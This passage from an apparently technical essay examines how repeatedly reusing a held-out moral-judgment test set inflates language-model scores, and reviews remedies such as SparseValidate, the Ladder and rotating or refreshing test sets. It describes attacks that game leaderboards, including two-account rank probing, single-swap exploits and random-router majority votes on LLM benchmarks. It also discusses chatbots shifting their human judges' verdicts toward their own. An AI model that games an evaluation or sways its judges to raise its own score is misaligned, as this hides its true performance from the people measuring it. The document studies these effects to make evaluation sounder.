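Limiting acceptances matters most for automated searches. Over 5,000 rounds of accept-or-reject answers, 5-point accuracy would require nearly 700,000 judgments with no limit on acceptances, but about 16,000 with a limit of ten.

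*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* expresses the same idea in terms of description length. If b bits are enough to record everything the developer has learned from the set, then an error that would have probability β on fresh data has probability at most 2^b × β on the reused set. The paper's SparseValidate program applies this principle. The developer sends it yes-or-no questions about the withheld set, worded so that "yes" signals a failure, such as whether a model scores more than ten points lower on the withheld cases than on an open set. The program answers truthfully and stops after m questions or B "yes" answers. Reuse can then multiply the chance of a false alarm by at most about m^B.

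Unlike Thresholdout, SparseValidate adds no noise, and it can answer questions that aren't about averages, such as whether agreement falls below 60% in any one moral domain. But it doesn't supply a corrected score when a model fails, and it allows few failures. By the paper's simple rule, the number of failures allowed, B, can be at most τ²n / ln m for m questions about n judgments with a tolerance of τ. For 20 questions about 1,000 judgments, that allows three failures at a tolerance of 10 points and none at 5.

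### The Ladder

Accept-or-reject answers can still reveal every held-out judgment if the developer asks often enough and the comparison is exact. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) shows this for a competition that publishes only ranks. A contestant with two accounts submits a random list of answers from one, changes a single answer and submits the new list from the other. The ranks show which list is better. The contestant repeats this for each question, always continuing from the better list, and ends with a perfect score.

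The Ladder of Blum and Hardt ignores such small differences. The organiser chooses a step size η, and for each submission the program does the following:

1. It scores the model on the withheld set without showing the result.
2. If the score beats the last published score by more than η, it rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it.
3. Otherwise it publishes the old score again.

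Suppose the step is 2 points and the published score is 80%. Revision D scores 81.5%, so the developer sees 80% again and cannot tell D from a revision that scored 60%. Revision E scores 82.7%, and the program publishes 82%. Revision F now has to beat 84% to change the published score.

Requiring each revision to raise the score by a minimum margin can prevent much of the false gain from ordinary selection. In the earlier example with 500 cases, the developer changed 16 answers at random in each round and kept every change that raised the score. This produced a false gain of around 7 points in 100 rounds, although the developer needed only one bit per round, indicating whether the score had risen. If the developer had required a gain of at least 2 points, or ten cases, only about one revision in 100 would have passed by luck, and the false gain would have been roughly 2 points.

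Blum and Hardt also prove a guarantee that holds however the developer behaves. It does not promise an accurate score for every model, only that the published score stays close to the true score of the best model so far. Each publication raises the score by roughly a step or more, so there can be only about 1/η of them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes the proof as pruning the tree of models that the developer might have built. After k submissions, the chance that the published score is off by more than ε + η is at most

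exp(−2ε²n + (1/η + 2) × log(4k/η) + 1).

With the best choice of step size, the error is on the order of the cube root of log(kn)/n, where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of held-out judgments. Because k appears only inside the logarithm, a developer can make many submissions without making the scores much less accurate.

The guarantee is still poor for a set of moral judgments. With 1,000 judgments, 20 submissions and 95% confidence, the formula gives an error bound of at least 30 percentage points whatever the step size, so a published score of 80% could correspond to a true agreement of 50%.

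Zheng's simplified version helps show how much of this comes from loose counting. It publishes the best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. With five-point rounding, each published score has 21 possible values and is never lower than the one before. Across all possible sequences of these scores, the developer could have built about 131 billion different models over 20 rounds. Putting that number into the formula for fixed models gives a margin of 12 points, and rounding adds up to 2.5. The total is about 15 points, which is half the original theorem's margin but still wider than the 9.4 points for plain accept-or-reject answers.

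Under Zheng's more optimistic rule of thumb, 1,000 cases give a precision of 10 points, and a million give a precision of one point. But the rule leaves out the constants and the logarithm in Zheng's theorem, which gives about 25 points for 1,000 cases and 20 submissions.

Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) introduces a variant with added randomness that reduces the error from the order of 1/n^(1/3) to 1/n^0.4. For n = 1,000 judgments, the error falls from 10 points to 6, ignoring constants and logarithms. Hardt shows that any further improvement would also improve the best known results for scoring every adaptively chosen model, which suggests that further improvement will be hard to find.

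### A version without a fixed step

The right step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also offer a parameter-free Ladder. It compares the new model with the best one so far, case by case, and calculates the standard deviation s of the differences. It publishes the new score if the new model leads by more than s/√n, where n is the number of cases.

The threshold therefore depends on how many answers changed. On 1,000 judgments, a revision has to lead the best model by about 20 cases if the two differ on 400, but by only about six if they differ on 40. This makes real improvements between similar models easier to detect, but a revision with no real advantage would still pass about 15% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test primarily heuristic, because it doesn't correct for repeated testing or for models built in response to earlier scores.

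They tested this version with their majority-vote attack on 4,000 random labels. They adapted the attack to use only the random submissions that had set a new record, since the Ladder revealed nothing about the others. The final score was no more inflated than the best score from the same number of random guesses. Each record makes the next one harder to set, so the attacker had only a few useful submissions to combine.

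Their other test used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of the Kaggle photograph-quality competition, from 1,785 submissions by 200 teams. The order hardly changed. Among the top ten entries, two swapped places in the private ranking and three moved in the public one, and the changes were not statistically significant. The Ladder evidently does little harm to a ranking that isn't distorted by overfitting. But the competition had little overfitting to prevent, and the contestants had seen full scores while working, so the test could not show how they would have behaved with less feedback.

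Zheng found a way to exploit the parameter-free version. The attacker submits a list of answers that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a one with a zero in each new submission. If both changes are correct, the lead is two cases, while the threshold is only √2 cases because so few answers changed. The submission passes, and the attacker makes the next swap from that list. Changing only one answer would not work, because even a correct change would give a lead equal to the threshold, and the submission would fail.

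An automated search for better prompts could do something similar even if nobody intended to cheat. Many of its edits would change only a few verdicts, and the parameter-free Ladder would accept an edit because of two or three lucky matches. Requiring a fixed minimum gain is safer for a small moral set.

### Several criteria and many rankings

The Ladder assumes that everyone wants the same ranking, which is often untrue of moral evaluations. ETHICS reports its five tasks separately, *MoReBench* marks each response against at least 20 criteria, and people who agree that honesty and loyalty both matter may weigh them differently.

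*How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies a leaderboard that allows for this by scoring each model on d criteria. After each submission, a user may request any weighting of the criteria, such as 70% honesty and 30% loyalty, and the leaderboard reports only the best weighted score that any model has reached so far. It therefore reveals about as little as the Ladder, except that there are many possible rankings.

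The number of test cases the best possible program needs for a fixed accuracy over k adaptive submissions depends on the number of criteria. If the number of criteria stays fixed, the requirement grows in proportion to log k, as it does for models fixed in advance. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log k, the requirement grows in proportion to √k, the rate for accurately scoring every adaptive submission. Between these cases, the increase in test cases due to adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

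A small example from the paper, restated as agreement scores, shows why extra criteria matter:

| Model | Honesty | Loyalty | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Second | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Third | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Under equal weighting, the second model beats the previous best by 10 points and the third reveals nothing new. But a user who cares only about loyalty will see the third model beat the second by 30 points. Each model is the best so far under some weighting, so each can reveal new information about the test set.

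Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the largest number of models that can take the lead in this way, one after another, each by a set margin. With one criterion and a 5-point margin, there can be only about 20. With many criteria, the number can grow exponentially. The proof constructs a long series of such models and pairs each with a question about the test data. The margins are wide enough that each new model leads under its own weighting, whatever the answer to its question. The reported best score therefore reveals the answer, so someone submitting models can learn the answers to as many adaptive questions as if the leaderboard had scored every model.

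The difficulty remains even if users fix their weightings before the first submission, or if the program names the leading model without giving its score. An analyst can submit a model alongside another whose score is known and learn which is better. Repeating the comparison with different known scores narrows down the first model's score.

The theorem does not specify the constant in "some constant times log k", but a simulation in the paper gives some idea of how many criteria this means in practice. With 2,000 test cases and 4,096 submissions, 36 criteria (three times the binary logarithm of 4,096) was the smallest number tested at which every random predictor's luck could show up in the reports. At the largest number of submissions, the 90th-percentile error was more than four times that of a leaderboard with a single weighting.

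Their proposed remedy, the Frontier Ladder, keeps a new model's scores only if they improve on the published ones by a margin under at least one allowed weighting of the criteria. It adds noise to that decision and to the scores it keeps. It has to consider all the allowed weightings, not just the one the current user requested, because a model that ranks poorly for someone who cares about honesty may be the best yet for someone who cares about loyalty. For a fixed number of criteria, the Frontier Ladder's error grows slowly, with log k.

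The constants make this remedy impractical for a small set of moral judgments. With two criteria and a target accuracy of 5 points, the paper's general limit on the number of releases is over 640,000. A developer who makes 100 submissions would stay far below it, so the limit offers no protection. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether simpler methods could work at realistic sample sizes.

### An attack on language-model benchmarks

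Allouah and Duchi tested whether the problem arises with real test data by attacking saved copies of four language-model benchmarks, each with five to ten criteria. They divided the questions into three parts: a reused part that supplied the feedback, a held-out part for checking the result, and a smaller part to help choose two existing models that tended to fail on different questions.

The attacker submits thousands of random "routers", each of which sends some questions to the first model and the rest to the second, then combines the promising ones by majority vote. Only this last submission depends on the feedback.

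The attack ran under two feedback rules. With scalar feedback, the attacker saw an overall score only when it set a new record. With Pareto feedback, the attacker saw a router's score on each criterion, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every criterion and better on at least one. The table gives results from 250 trials with different random splits. A false winner is a final router that beat all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The gap is the largest difference during a trial between the best published score and the best held-out score. In 90% of trials, the gap was no larger than the figure shown.

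| Benchmark (criteria) | Gap, Pareto | Gap, scalar | False winners, Pareto | False winners, scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities (5) | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench (6) | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite (10) | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard (6) | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

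No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. On HELM Lite, Pareto feedback revealed nearly 13,000 of the attacker's 32,765 random routers on average, whereas scalar feedback revealed almost none.

Part of each gap is ordinary sampling error. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions and 408 held-out ones, so scores on the two parts would often differ by several points even without an attack. Comparing the two kinds of feedback is more informative because both used the same splits. Pareto feedback produced the larger gap on all four benchmarks.

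The scalar results are also less reassuring than the averages suggest. On three of the benchmarks, the attacker saw only about two record scores from random routers per trial, yet still produced false winners more than half the time. A record score among thousands of random routers is probably lucky, so hiding all the other scores doesn't prevent selection on luck.

Requiring a minimum gain of half a point cut the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities from 93% to 67% with Pareto feedback and from 56% to 8% with scalar feedback. Higher minimums reduced the rate further, but eventually they withheld real improvements and made the published scores less accurate.

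The attack shows that real benchmarks have the weakness, but no ordinary developer submits 32,000 random routers. Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often the problem occurs in normal development. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons influenced later models, then checking whether the gains also appeared on fresh data.

### Scores by moral principle

A moral evaluation with five principles has as many criteria as HELM Capabilities, but usually fewer cases per criterion. If 1,000 judgments are divided evenly among five principles, each principle's score rests on 200 cases. At 80% agreement, that score has a standard error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the whole set.

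Separate scores also make records much more common. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good revisions with independent errors. On a single overall score, the second has a one-in-two chance of setting a record, the third one in three, and so on, for a total of about five records. With five independent scores and Pareto feedback, about 59 of the 100 revisions would be visible, by a standard formula for random points. Real revisions resemble one another, so the number would probably be lower, but a developer who keeps any revision that "makes progress on at least one principle" will keep many even when none is actually better.

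Developers can sometimes still look at separate principles. Allouah and Duchi show that the problem comes mainly from allowing arbitrary combinations. If users may compare models on only one criterion at a time, the number of possible records grows in proportion to the number of criteria. Ten principles with a 5-point margin allow at most 201 records, which is many more than a single score allows but avoids the exponential growth.

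A developer could also fix the weights for each principle before the first round and accept or reject revisions on the overall score alone. The choice of weights matters for a moral model because it determines how much a gain in honesty can compensate for a loss in loyalty. With equal weights, a revision that gained six points on honesty and lost five on loyalty would pass. The developer could add a rule that no principle's score may fall by more than a set amount. The result would still be only one bit, pass or fail, because the program need not reveal which condition failed.

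### What the developer can no longer learn

That last rule protects the set by hiding why a revision was rejected, which is what the developer most wants to know. The revision may have become too strict about promises, or it may have misread long cases, but the developer sees only "reject" and has to guess which.

Reporting more detail increases the number of judgments needed. If the program reported a pass or fail for each of five principles, 20 rounds would require about 13,900 judgments for 5-point accuracy instead of 3,510. Showing the developer one failed case per round would reveal about as much as a full score, because the program could have picked any of 1,000 cases. The developer would also know the text of that case.

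It is usually better to diagnose failures on other data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* suggests a similar approach for SparseValidate, using a separate dataset to get detailed estimates when a model fails. A developer with 1,000 considered judgments could study 300 of them and withhold 700 for accept-or-reject decisions. Over 20 rounds, the guaranteed margin on the withheld judgments would widen from 9.4 points to 11.2, which seems a reasonable tradeoff for being able to read the model's mistakes.

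An accept-or-reject rule can compare each revision with the current model on the withheld cases alone, so the open cases don't have to come from the same source as the withheld ones, as they do with Thresholdout. The developer can use crowd verdicts, customer complaints or invented dilemmas to find the model's faults, and the number of possible models stays the same as long as none of that material reveals anything about the withheld set.

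Requiring a minimum gain also makes the developer reject some real improvements. Suppose a revision changes 10% of the verdicts on 1,000 cases and has a true advantage of one point. The measured lead has a standard deviation of about one point, so the revision has only a 2% chance of clearing a 3-point margin. A revision with no advantage would clear it about once in 700 tries. The developer can make several more changes to a rejected revision and resubmit it, and the combined gain may then be large enough to pass. This is slower than accepting every revision that raises the score slightly, and the developer needs some other reason, such as fewer mistakes on the open cases, to believe that the unconfirmed changes are improvements.

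## Does rotating or refreshing the moral test set solve the problem?

Fresh judgments remove adaptive overfitting from the next score, because no one has yet used them to choose a model. Rotating among old test sets does not remove it. However, fresh moral judgments are expensive to collect, and they can differ from the old ones for reasons unrelated to the models.

### Four schemes and their costs

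A developer can use more than one set of judgments in four main ways:

- A sealed set stays unused until one final test.
- In a rotation, the developer takes several sets in turn and returns to the first after the last.
- With demotion, a used test set becomes a validation set and a new test set replaces it.
- With continual collection, people keep judging new cases, and the developer scores each finished model only on cases that people judged afterwards.

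The sealed set needs the fewest judgments. By the formula for fixed models, one score needs about 740 judgments to be accurate within 5 points at 95% confidence. That figure is cautious, since the normal approximation gives about 250 for a model that truly agrees with 80% of judgments. But the set works only once. A developer who expected 86% and gets 79% knows something went wrong but has no sealed set left to test the fix.

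The developer could get a reliable score in each of 20 rounds by gathering a new set every time. For all 20 scores to be within 5 points of the truth, each set needs about 1,340 judgments, or about 26,700 in total. Hubis and colleagues treat this scheme as the baseline their own system has to beat. If five people spend ten minutes each on every case, the 20 fresh sets take over 22,000 hours of work, compared with about 620 for the sealed set.

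The ease.ml/meter system makes each test set last for many rounds before replacing it. Developers can read the validation cases freely, but only the people who label the data can decrypt the test set. After each round, the system reports which of several ranges contains the gap between the validation and test scores. After the agreed number of rounds, it requests a new test set and releases the old one to the developers, who can then study its cases.

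The test set size needed depends on how much the program reports. With five ranges and 20 rounds, the formula gives about 7,200 judgments for 5-point accuracy. If the program reports only the widest gap so far, its report can change at most four times, and about 2,900 judgments are enough. The table compares the schemes over 20 rounds.

| Scheme | Judgments for 5-point accuracy |
|---|---|
| Sealed set, one score at the end | 740 |
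| One test set, only the widest gap so far reported, then demotion | 2,900 |
| One test set, accept or reject each round | 3,510 |
| One test set, one of five ranges reported each round, then demotion | 7,200 |
| A fresh set every round | 26,700 |
| One test set, full score every round | 43,500 |

The last row covers the worst case, and ordinary development is probably far from it. Still, going by the table, accept-or-reject answers during development and a sealed set for the final model seem a sensible combination for a small budget. The sealed set adds only 740 judgments, and no earlier choice has influenced its score.

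Continual collection can cost less than the table implies if the developer doesn't need 5-point accuracy every round. Suppose people judge 200 new cases after each round. At 80% agreement, the estimate from one batch has a standard error of 2.8 points, which is too noisy for choosing between two revisions. Ten batches contain 2,000 cases and estimate the ten models' average true agreement with a standard error of 0.9 points. The developer can compare this estimate with the same models' average score on the reused set to tell whether those scores have become badly inflated.

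### Why a rest does not restore an old set

Suppose a developer divides 1,000 judgments into four sets of 250 and uses them in turn for 20 rounds. Each set is new during the first four rounds, so this is equivalent to collecting a fresh set each time. In the fifth round the developer reuses the first set, on which revision C won because it happened to match a few judgments about promises. The current model descends from C, so any of those chance matches that survived the intervening rounds will raise the score again.

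Setting the first test set aside, however long, does not restore its independence. The set would be independent again only if the developer discarded every model and decision that its scores had influenced.

Rotation doesn't improve the worst case, in which the false gain grows with √(k/n) for k queries on n judgments. Each of four sets receives a quarter of the queries and holds a quarter of the judgments, so the ratio stays the same. In ordinary selection, rotation makes the false gain slightly worse, since the best of three equally good, independent models gains about 2.1 points by luck on 250 judgments and 1.1 points on 1,000.

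A developer may still learn something when a revision that won on one set does badly on the next. But pooling the four sets would have made a lucky win less likely.

### Test items that reach the training data

Replacing a set also helps against contamination, which recent evidence suggests has become a serious problem for public benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four public base models, which are language models not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, and let it keep writing after it answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test set.

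The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if it was absent from the prompt and the model reproduced the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They checked 20 benchmarks, and the table gives leak rates for three of them. The last row gives the drop in each model's average score over all 20 when leaked items count as wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
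|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (general knowledge) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| Drop in average score | 1.5 points | 1.3 points | 5.0 points | 16.6 points |

ERNIE-5.5-Flash had the highest average of the four before the adjustment and the lowest after it. The adjusted scores may be too low, because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. But the leak rates are probably underestimates, since a model can learn from a test item without being able to recite it word for word.

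None of the 20 benchmarks is a dedicated test of moral judgment, but ETHICS and MoralChoice are as public as GSM8K, so there is little reason to think they are safer. A developer who builds on someone else's base model inherits whatever that model has memorised. The developer should therefore keep a demoted moral set private, because the set is no longer useful even for validation once a base model has learned its verdicts.

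### Moral tests written by machines

Since human judgments are slow to collect, researchers have tried to have language models write new moral tests on demand. DeNEVIL, which Duan, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *DENEVIL*, introduced, tests whether a model's own writing violates a stated moral principle. It starts from 522 short principles, such as "Don't discriminate based on nationality", and works as follows:

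1. ChatGPT writes a short everyday story in which someone breaks the principle, often without meaning to.
2. ChatGPT splits the story into an opening and an ending that contains the violation.
3. A language model, which may be the one under test, writes several new endings that break the principle. A separate classifier (a model trained to sort texts into categories) helps to pick out the clearest violations.
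4. The language model proposes new openings that would be likely to lead to those endings. The program keeps the promising ones and repeats steps 3 and 4.
5. The model under test receives only the finished opening and continues the story ten times. The classifier decides whether each continuation breaks the principle.

The result was a set of 2,397 story openings. About 70% of ChatGPT's continuations broke the principle in question.

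That figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT would agree with human moral judgments. The procedure searches for openings that lead to violations, so they are not a fair sample of any wider range of cases. A writer can also tell a story in which a landlord turns away a foreign tenant without approving of what the landlord does. Duan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did worse than the less capable ChatGPT, and they suggest that GPT-4's more elaborate stories may have given its characters more chances to misbehave.

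GETA comes closer to an ordinary test. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, whose lead author is not the Jiang of the Delphi study, adapted a method that examiners use to match questions to each candidate's ability. The method assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

1 / (1 + e^(−c(a − b))),

where a is the candidate's ability, b is the question's difficulty and c measures how sharply the question separates strong candidates from weak ones. If a equals b, the probability is one half. With c = 2, a candidate whose ability is one unit above the difficulty answers correctly 88% of the time. A question tells the examiner most about a candidate when the probability is near one half, because the answer to a very easy or very hard question is predictable.

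The ethics part of GETA begins with 5,000 items from ETHICS and the answers that eight language models gave to them. From these answers it estimates the difficulty of the items and trains a smaller language model to write new items of a requested difficulty. It then tests each of the eight models in ten rounds:

1. The program estimates the model's ability from its answers so far.
2. It sets the desired difficulty equal to that ability and generates 100 new items.
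3. All eight models answer the items, and the program uses their answers to estimate how difficult the items really are.
4. The ten items closest to the desired difficulty count towards the ability estimate.
5. Items that miss the desired difficulty by a wide margin go into further training for the item writer, which can then learn to produce harder questions.

Jiang and colleagues compared the results of one such test, which used only about 150 items per model, with public safety leaderboards and with the models' performance on unseen test items. The correlation averaged 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still 0.86 when they replaced the item writer with a fixed pool of items, so writing new items helped only slightly on this measure.

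### Who gives the verdict?

Models, not people, judge the new items in GETA's ethics test. For everyday cases and questions of justice, a classifier trained on ETHICS decides whether an action or excuse is acceptable, and GPT-3.5-Turbo checks whether the tested model gave the same answer. A refusal to answer doesn't count against the tested model. For questions about virtue, GETA extracts the character trait the tested model named, and a classifier decides whether that trait fits the story.

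The classifier for everyday cases matched the human verdicts on 89% of the ordinary ETHICS test items but only 66% of a harder set. The 89% may be slightly too high, because Jiang and colleagues chose the version that scored best on those same ordinary items.

Errors of this size can hide real differences between models. If a model is right with probability p, the classifier is right with probability q, and their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent, they agree with probability

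pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

With q = 0.66, a model that is right 80% of the time agrees with the classifier on 59.6% of cases, and a model that is right 90% of the time agrees on 62.8%. A ten-point improvement in moral accuracy therefore raises agreement by only about three points.

Adaptive difficulty may make this worse. The program rates an item as difficult when many models' answers differ from the classifier's verdict, which also happens when the classifier is wrong. It also favors items that separate strong models from weak ones, which should remove some mistaken items but not all. In one published example, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to name the virtue or vice shown by a masked man who did not care whom he killed. It answered "malevolent" once and "vice" three times. Its estimated ability fell in that round, although other items may have contributed.

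New cases also don't prevent overfitting to the classifier. A developer who runs GETA after every revision gets new items each time, so luck with particular cases averages out, but the same classifier judges all of them. Revisions that share its mistakes will keep scoring well, even on 100,000 more cases, because the classifier will make the same mistakes on those too.

Machine verdicts therefore cannot stand in for considered judgments. The classifiers learned mainly from crowdworkers' quick verdicts on clear cases, so they are least reliable on new dilemmas at the limit of a model's ability. It is more promising to have machines draft the cases and people judge them. This would save writing time and add variety, but the judging in the earlier example would still take 22,000 hours.

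### When the judgments themselves have changed

The figures in the first table rest on the assumption that every set samples the same target population. Hubis and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their system and add that the population inevitably changes in many applications. For moral judgments, this can happen if, for example, public opinion shifts, the new judges differ from the old ones, or someone rewords the cases or the instructions.

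Suppose a developer has used 1,000 cases for many rounds and now gathers 1,000 new ones. The selected model scores 86% on the old set and 81% on the new one. The developer also scores an early model, finished before the first query, which never competed on the old set. It falls from 74% to 71%. Selection can't have inflated the early model's old score, so its three-point drop suggests that the new judgments are about three points harder to match. The remaining two points of the selected model's drop look like overfitting:

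(86 − 81) − (74 − 71) = 2.

The new ImageNet test sets allowed a similar comparison between older and newer models.

With 1,000 cases in each set, luck alone could easily produce a two-point result, so it is not much evidence. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of the cases in each set, and one model leads by d, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √((0.2 − d²)/1,000). That is about 1.4 points for each set, or 1.9 points when the errors from both sets are combined. The developer would need about 3,800 cases in each set for two points to equal two standard errors.

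The calculation also holds only if the shift lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which it may not. Suppose the new judges reverse a random share f of the verdicts. The score of a model with agreement p then falls by f × (2p − 1), because the reversals turn some of its matches into misses and some of its misses into matches. For the early model's score to fall three points, f must be 6.25%. The same reversals would lower the selected model's score by 4.5 points, leaving only half a point to be explained by overfitting.

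Harder cases can have the opposite effect, lowering a stronger model's score less than a weaker model's. If a harder test moves every model the same distance along the normal curve, as in Recht and colleagues' illustration, a test that lowers one model from 74% to 71% would lower another from 86% to 83.9%.

| Assumption about the shift | Expected new score of the selected model | Left over for overfitting |
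|---|---|---|
| Both models lose the same number of points | 83.0% | 2.0 points |
| New judges reverse random verdicts | 81.5% | 0.5 points |
| The new cases are harder | 83.9% | 2.9 points |

The early model's score could also drop more than the selected model's if moral opinion has changed since the old set was collected, because a model trained on recent text may follow the new opinion better than one trained two years earlier. The developer should therefore choose an early model with training data similar to the selected model's where possible.

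Without such a comparison, a drop is very hard to interpret. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also tested two coding models on 89 familiar tasks after other researchers slightly changed the requirements or the starting code. The models' scores fell by 13.3 and 15.8 points. Both models were recent enough that their developers could have tuned them to the original tasks. The drops may well come from overfitting, but the changed tasks may also be harder.

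### Re-judging old cases and sharing anchor cases

The developer can learn more by asking the new judges to judge the old cases as well. Suppose the selected model scores 86% on the old cases with the old verdicts, 83% on the old cases with the new verdicts, and 81% on the new cases. The early model scores 74%, 72% and 71%. When only the verdicts changed, the selected model lost one point more than the early model, which suggests that it had fitted peculiarities of the old judges. When the cases changed too, it again lost one point more, which suggests that it had also fitted the particular cases. Confirming differences this small would require larger test sets, but the method can separate two kinds of overfitting that are mixed together when the developer compares only the old and new test scores.

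The new verdicts on old cases can also mislead. If suitable judges split 55 to 45 on a case, two independent panels of five would reach different majority verdicts about 48% of the time. If 200 of the 1,000 cases were like this, nearly 100 verdicts would change even if nobody had changed their opinion. The developer should therefore compare the share of judges who called each action wrong, as well as the majority verdicts, and use larger panels for contested cases.

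The developer could find out why verdicts changed by varying one thing at a time. If the original judges reconsider the old cases in the old wording and answer differently, their opinions have probably changed. If the original judges give the same answers but new judges don't, the difference comes from who is judging. The developer could test the effect of wording by randomly giving half of the new judges the old instructions.

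Re-judging everything doubles the work of a refresh. It takes less work to have every new panel judge the same small group of anchor cases alongside its new ones. If verdicts on the anchors stay the same from year to year, a drop in the model's score probably did not come from a change in opinion or in the judges.

Suppose 20 people judge each of 100 anchor cases this year and 20 others judge each of them next year. If every vote is independent, the change in the average share of "wrong" votes has a standard error of at most 1.6 points. Real panels would be less precise, since one strict judge affects many cases. The average can also stay the same if people become stricter about lying and more lenient about disobedience, so it is safer to choose anchors from every moral domain in the set and report each domain separately.

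The anchors are a fair comparison only if the developer keeps them out of the selection loop. Otherwise, the model could score well on them by luck while its agreement with judgments on other cases declined.

### When the judges have talked to an AI

Unlike the new photographs for ImageNet, fresh moral judgments may depend on the models they are used to test, because the judges may have discussed moral questions with those models or similar ones.

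Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, measured how much such conversations can change people's answers. They built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued for whatever produced the most overall well-being. First, 124 participants judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each participant discussed all 20 with one of the chatbots, assigned at random, and judged them again. Two weeks after that, they judged them once more without help.

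The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate two separate tendencies in each person, one towards following moral rules and one towards maximising well-being. Participants who talked to the rule-based chatbot moved towards rules, and those who talked to the other chatbot moved towards well-being. Neither group changed significantly in the other tendency. Immediately after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on following rules and 0.98 on maximising well-being. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

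The difference on following rules shrank by about two-fifths, though Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight. Because every group used a chatbot, the experiment can't show exactly how far each chatbot moved people's answers. The difference between the two randomly assigned groups is still good evidence that the chatbots influenced those answers. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting effect may come from remembered arguments. Such memories would also matter for a test set whose judges had asked a chatbot about similar cases.

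A single counterargument can also change a person's moral judgment. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan about two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, pulling a switch makes a runaway trolley kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. After each participant answered, ChatGPT argued for the opposite view. About 32% then reversed their judgment in the switch case, and 37% in the footbridge case.

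These rates probably overstate the effect of the arguments, since some people change their minds when they simply answer twice, and the study had no comparison group without a counterargument. Tamura and colleagues did not compare ChatGPT's arguments with a human's, but they cite a meta-analysis that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between humans and language models. More relevant here, people were more likely to reverse a judgment if they had felt less confident in it or found it harder, while general trust in AI and experience with language models made no clear difference. A chatbot's arguments therefore probably have the most effect on contested cases, which are also where false gains are largest.

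To illustrate how this could hide overfitting, suppose a model agrees with 80% of the verdicts that people would give without its help. If it argued with everyone who disagreed and a third of them adopted its verdict, its agreement would rise to nearly 87%. If only one judge in five had talked to it, the rise would be about 1.3 points. The early model would gain less, unless it happened to give the same verdicts. A selected model that had overfitted by two points might then appear to have overfitted by less than one.

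Both experiments used chatbots that deliberately argued for a position, and everyday conversations may have weaker effects. But a single model may give millions of users similar arguments, whereas people arguing with one another make more varied ones. The developer could keep AI systems out of the judging sessions and record how often each judge uses them. That would not remove influence from the previous month, since the two-week results suggest that such influence can last. Judgments gathered before a model's release are safer from its influence, and anchor cases from that time could help reveal whether judges later move towards the model's views.

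A judge who changes their mind because of a good argument may also have a better-considered judgment. But the model's score would rise whether the argument was good or merely persuasive, so a higher score isn't evidence that the judgment improved.

### Judgments separated by century

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to study moral change over a much longer period. The researchers trained a smaller and a larger language model on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, using 38 gigabytes in total. The 18 models stand in for people of their time. The researchers asked them over 5,000 questions, some drawn from the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, and summarised each model's answers as scores on 19 dimensions of morality and worldview.

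ProgressGym then sets three tasks for methods that align a model with human values. The first is to keep up with values as they change from century to century, and the second is to predict how they will change next. The third simulates influence in both directions. The AI model learns from the substitute for human opinion, and that substitute is then trained further on the AI's output. The program compares how values change in this simulation with how they changed in the historical models, which had no AI influence.

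If a developer added new verdicts to a moral test set and reported one average for old and new together, a model could gain on recent judgments and lose on older ones with no change in its score. The set should at least record the date of every judgment, so that the developer can report each period separately. Separate reporting would not settle which period's judgments a model ought to match.

ProgressGym can't supply the missing human judgments, because its historical verdicts come from language models, not people. Those models started as versions of Llama 3, which had already been trained on modern text, so some modern attitudes may remain in the 13th-century model. Over 99% of the documents are in English, and few people in earlier centuries left any writing. The models are also a century apart, which is far longer than the year or two between refreshes of a test set.

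Historical verdicts could still be useful for testing the methods themselves. A researcher could repeatedly select models on a small set of 18th-century verdicts, then score them on new cases, first against 18th-century verdicts and then against 19th-century ones. The scores against 18th-century verdicts would measure the overfitting directly, and the researcher could check whether the comparison with an early model gives the right answer when the moral shift is known.

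## If overfitting were prevented, would a higher score show moral improvement?

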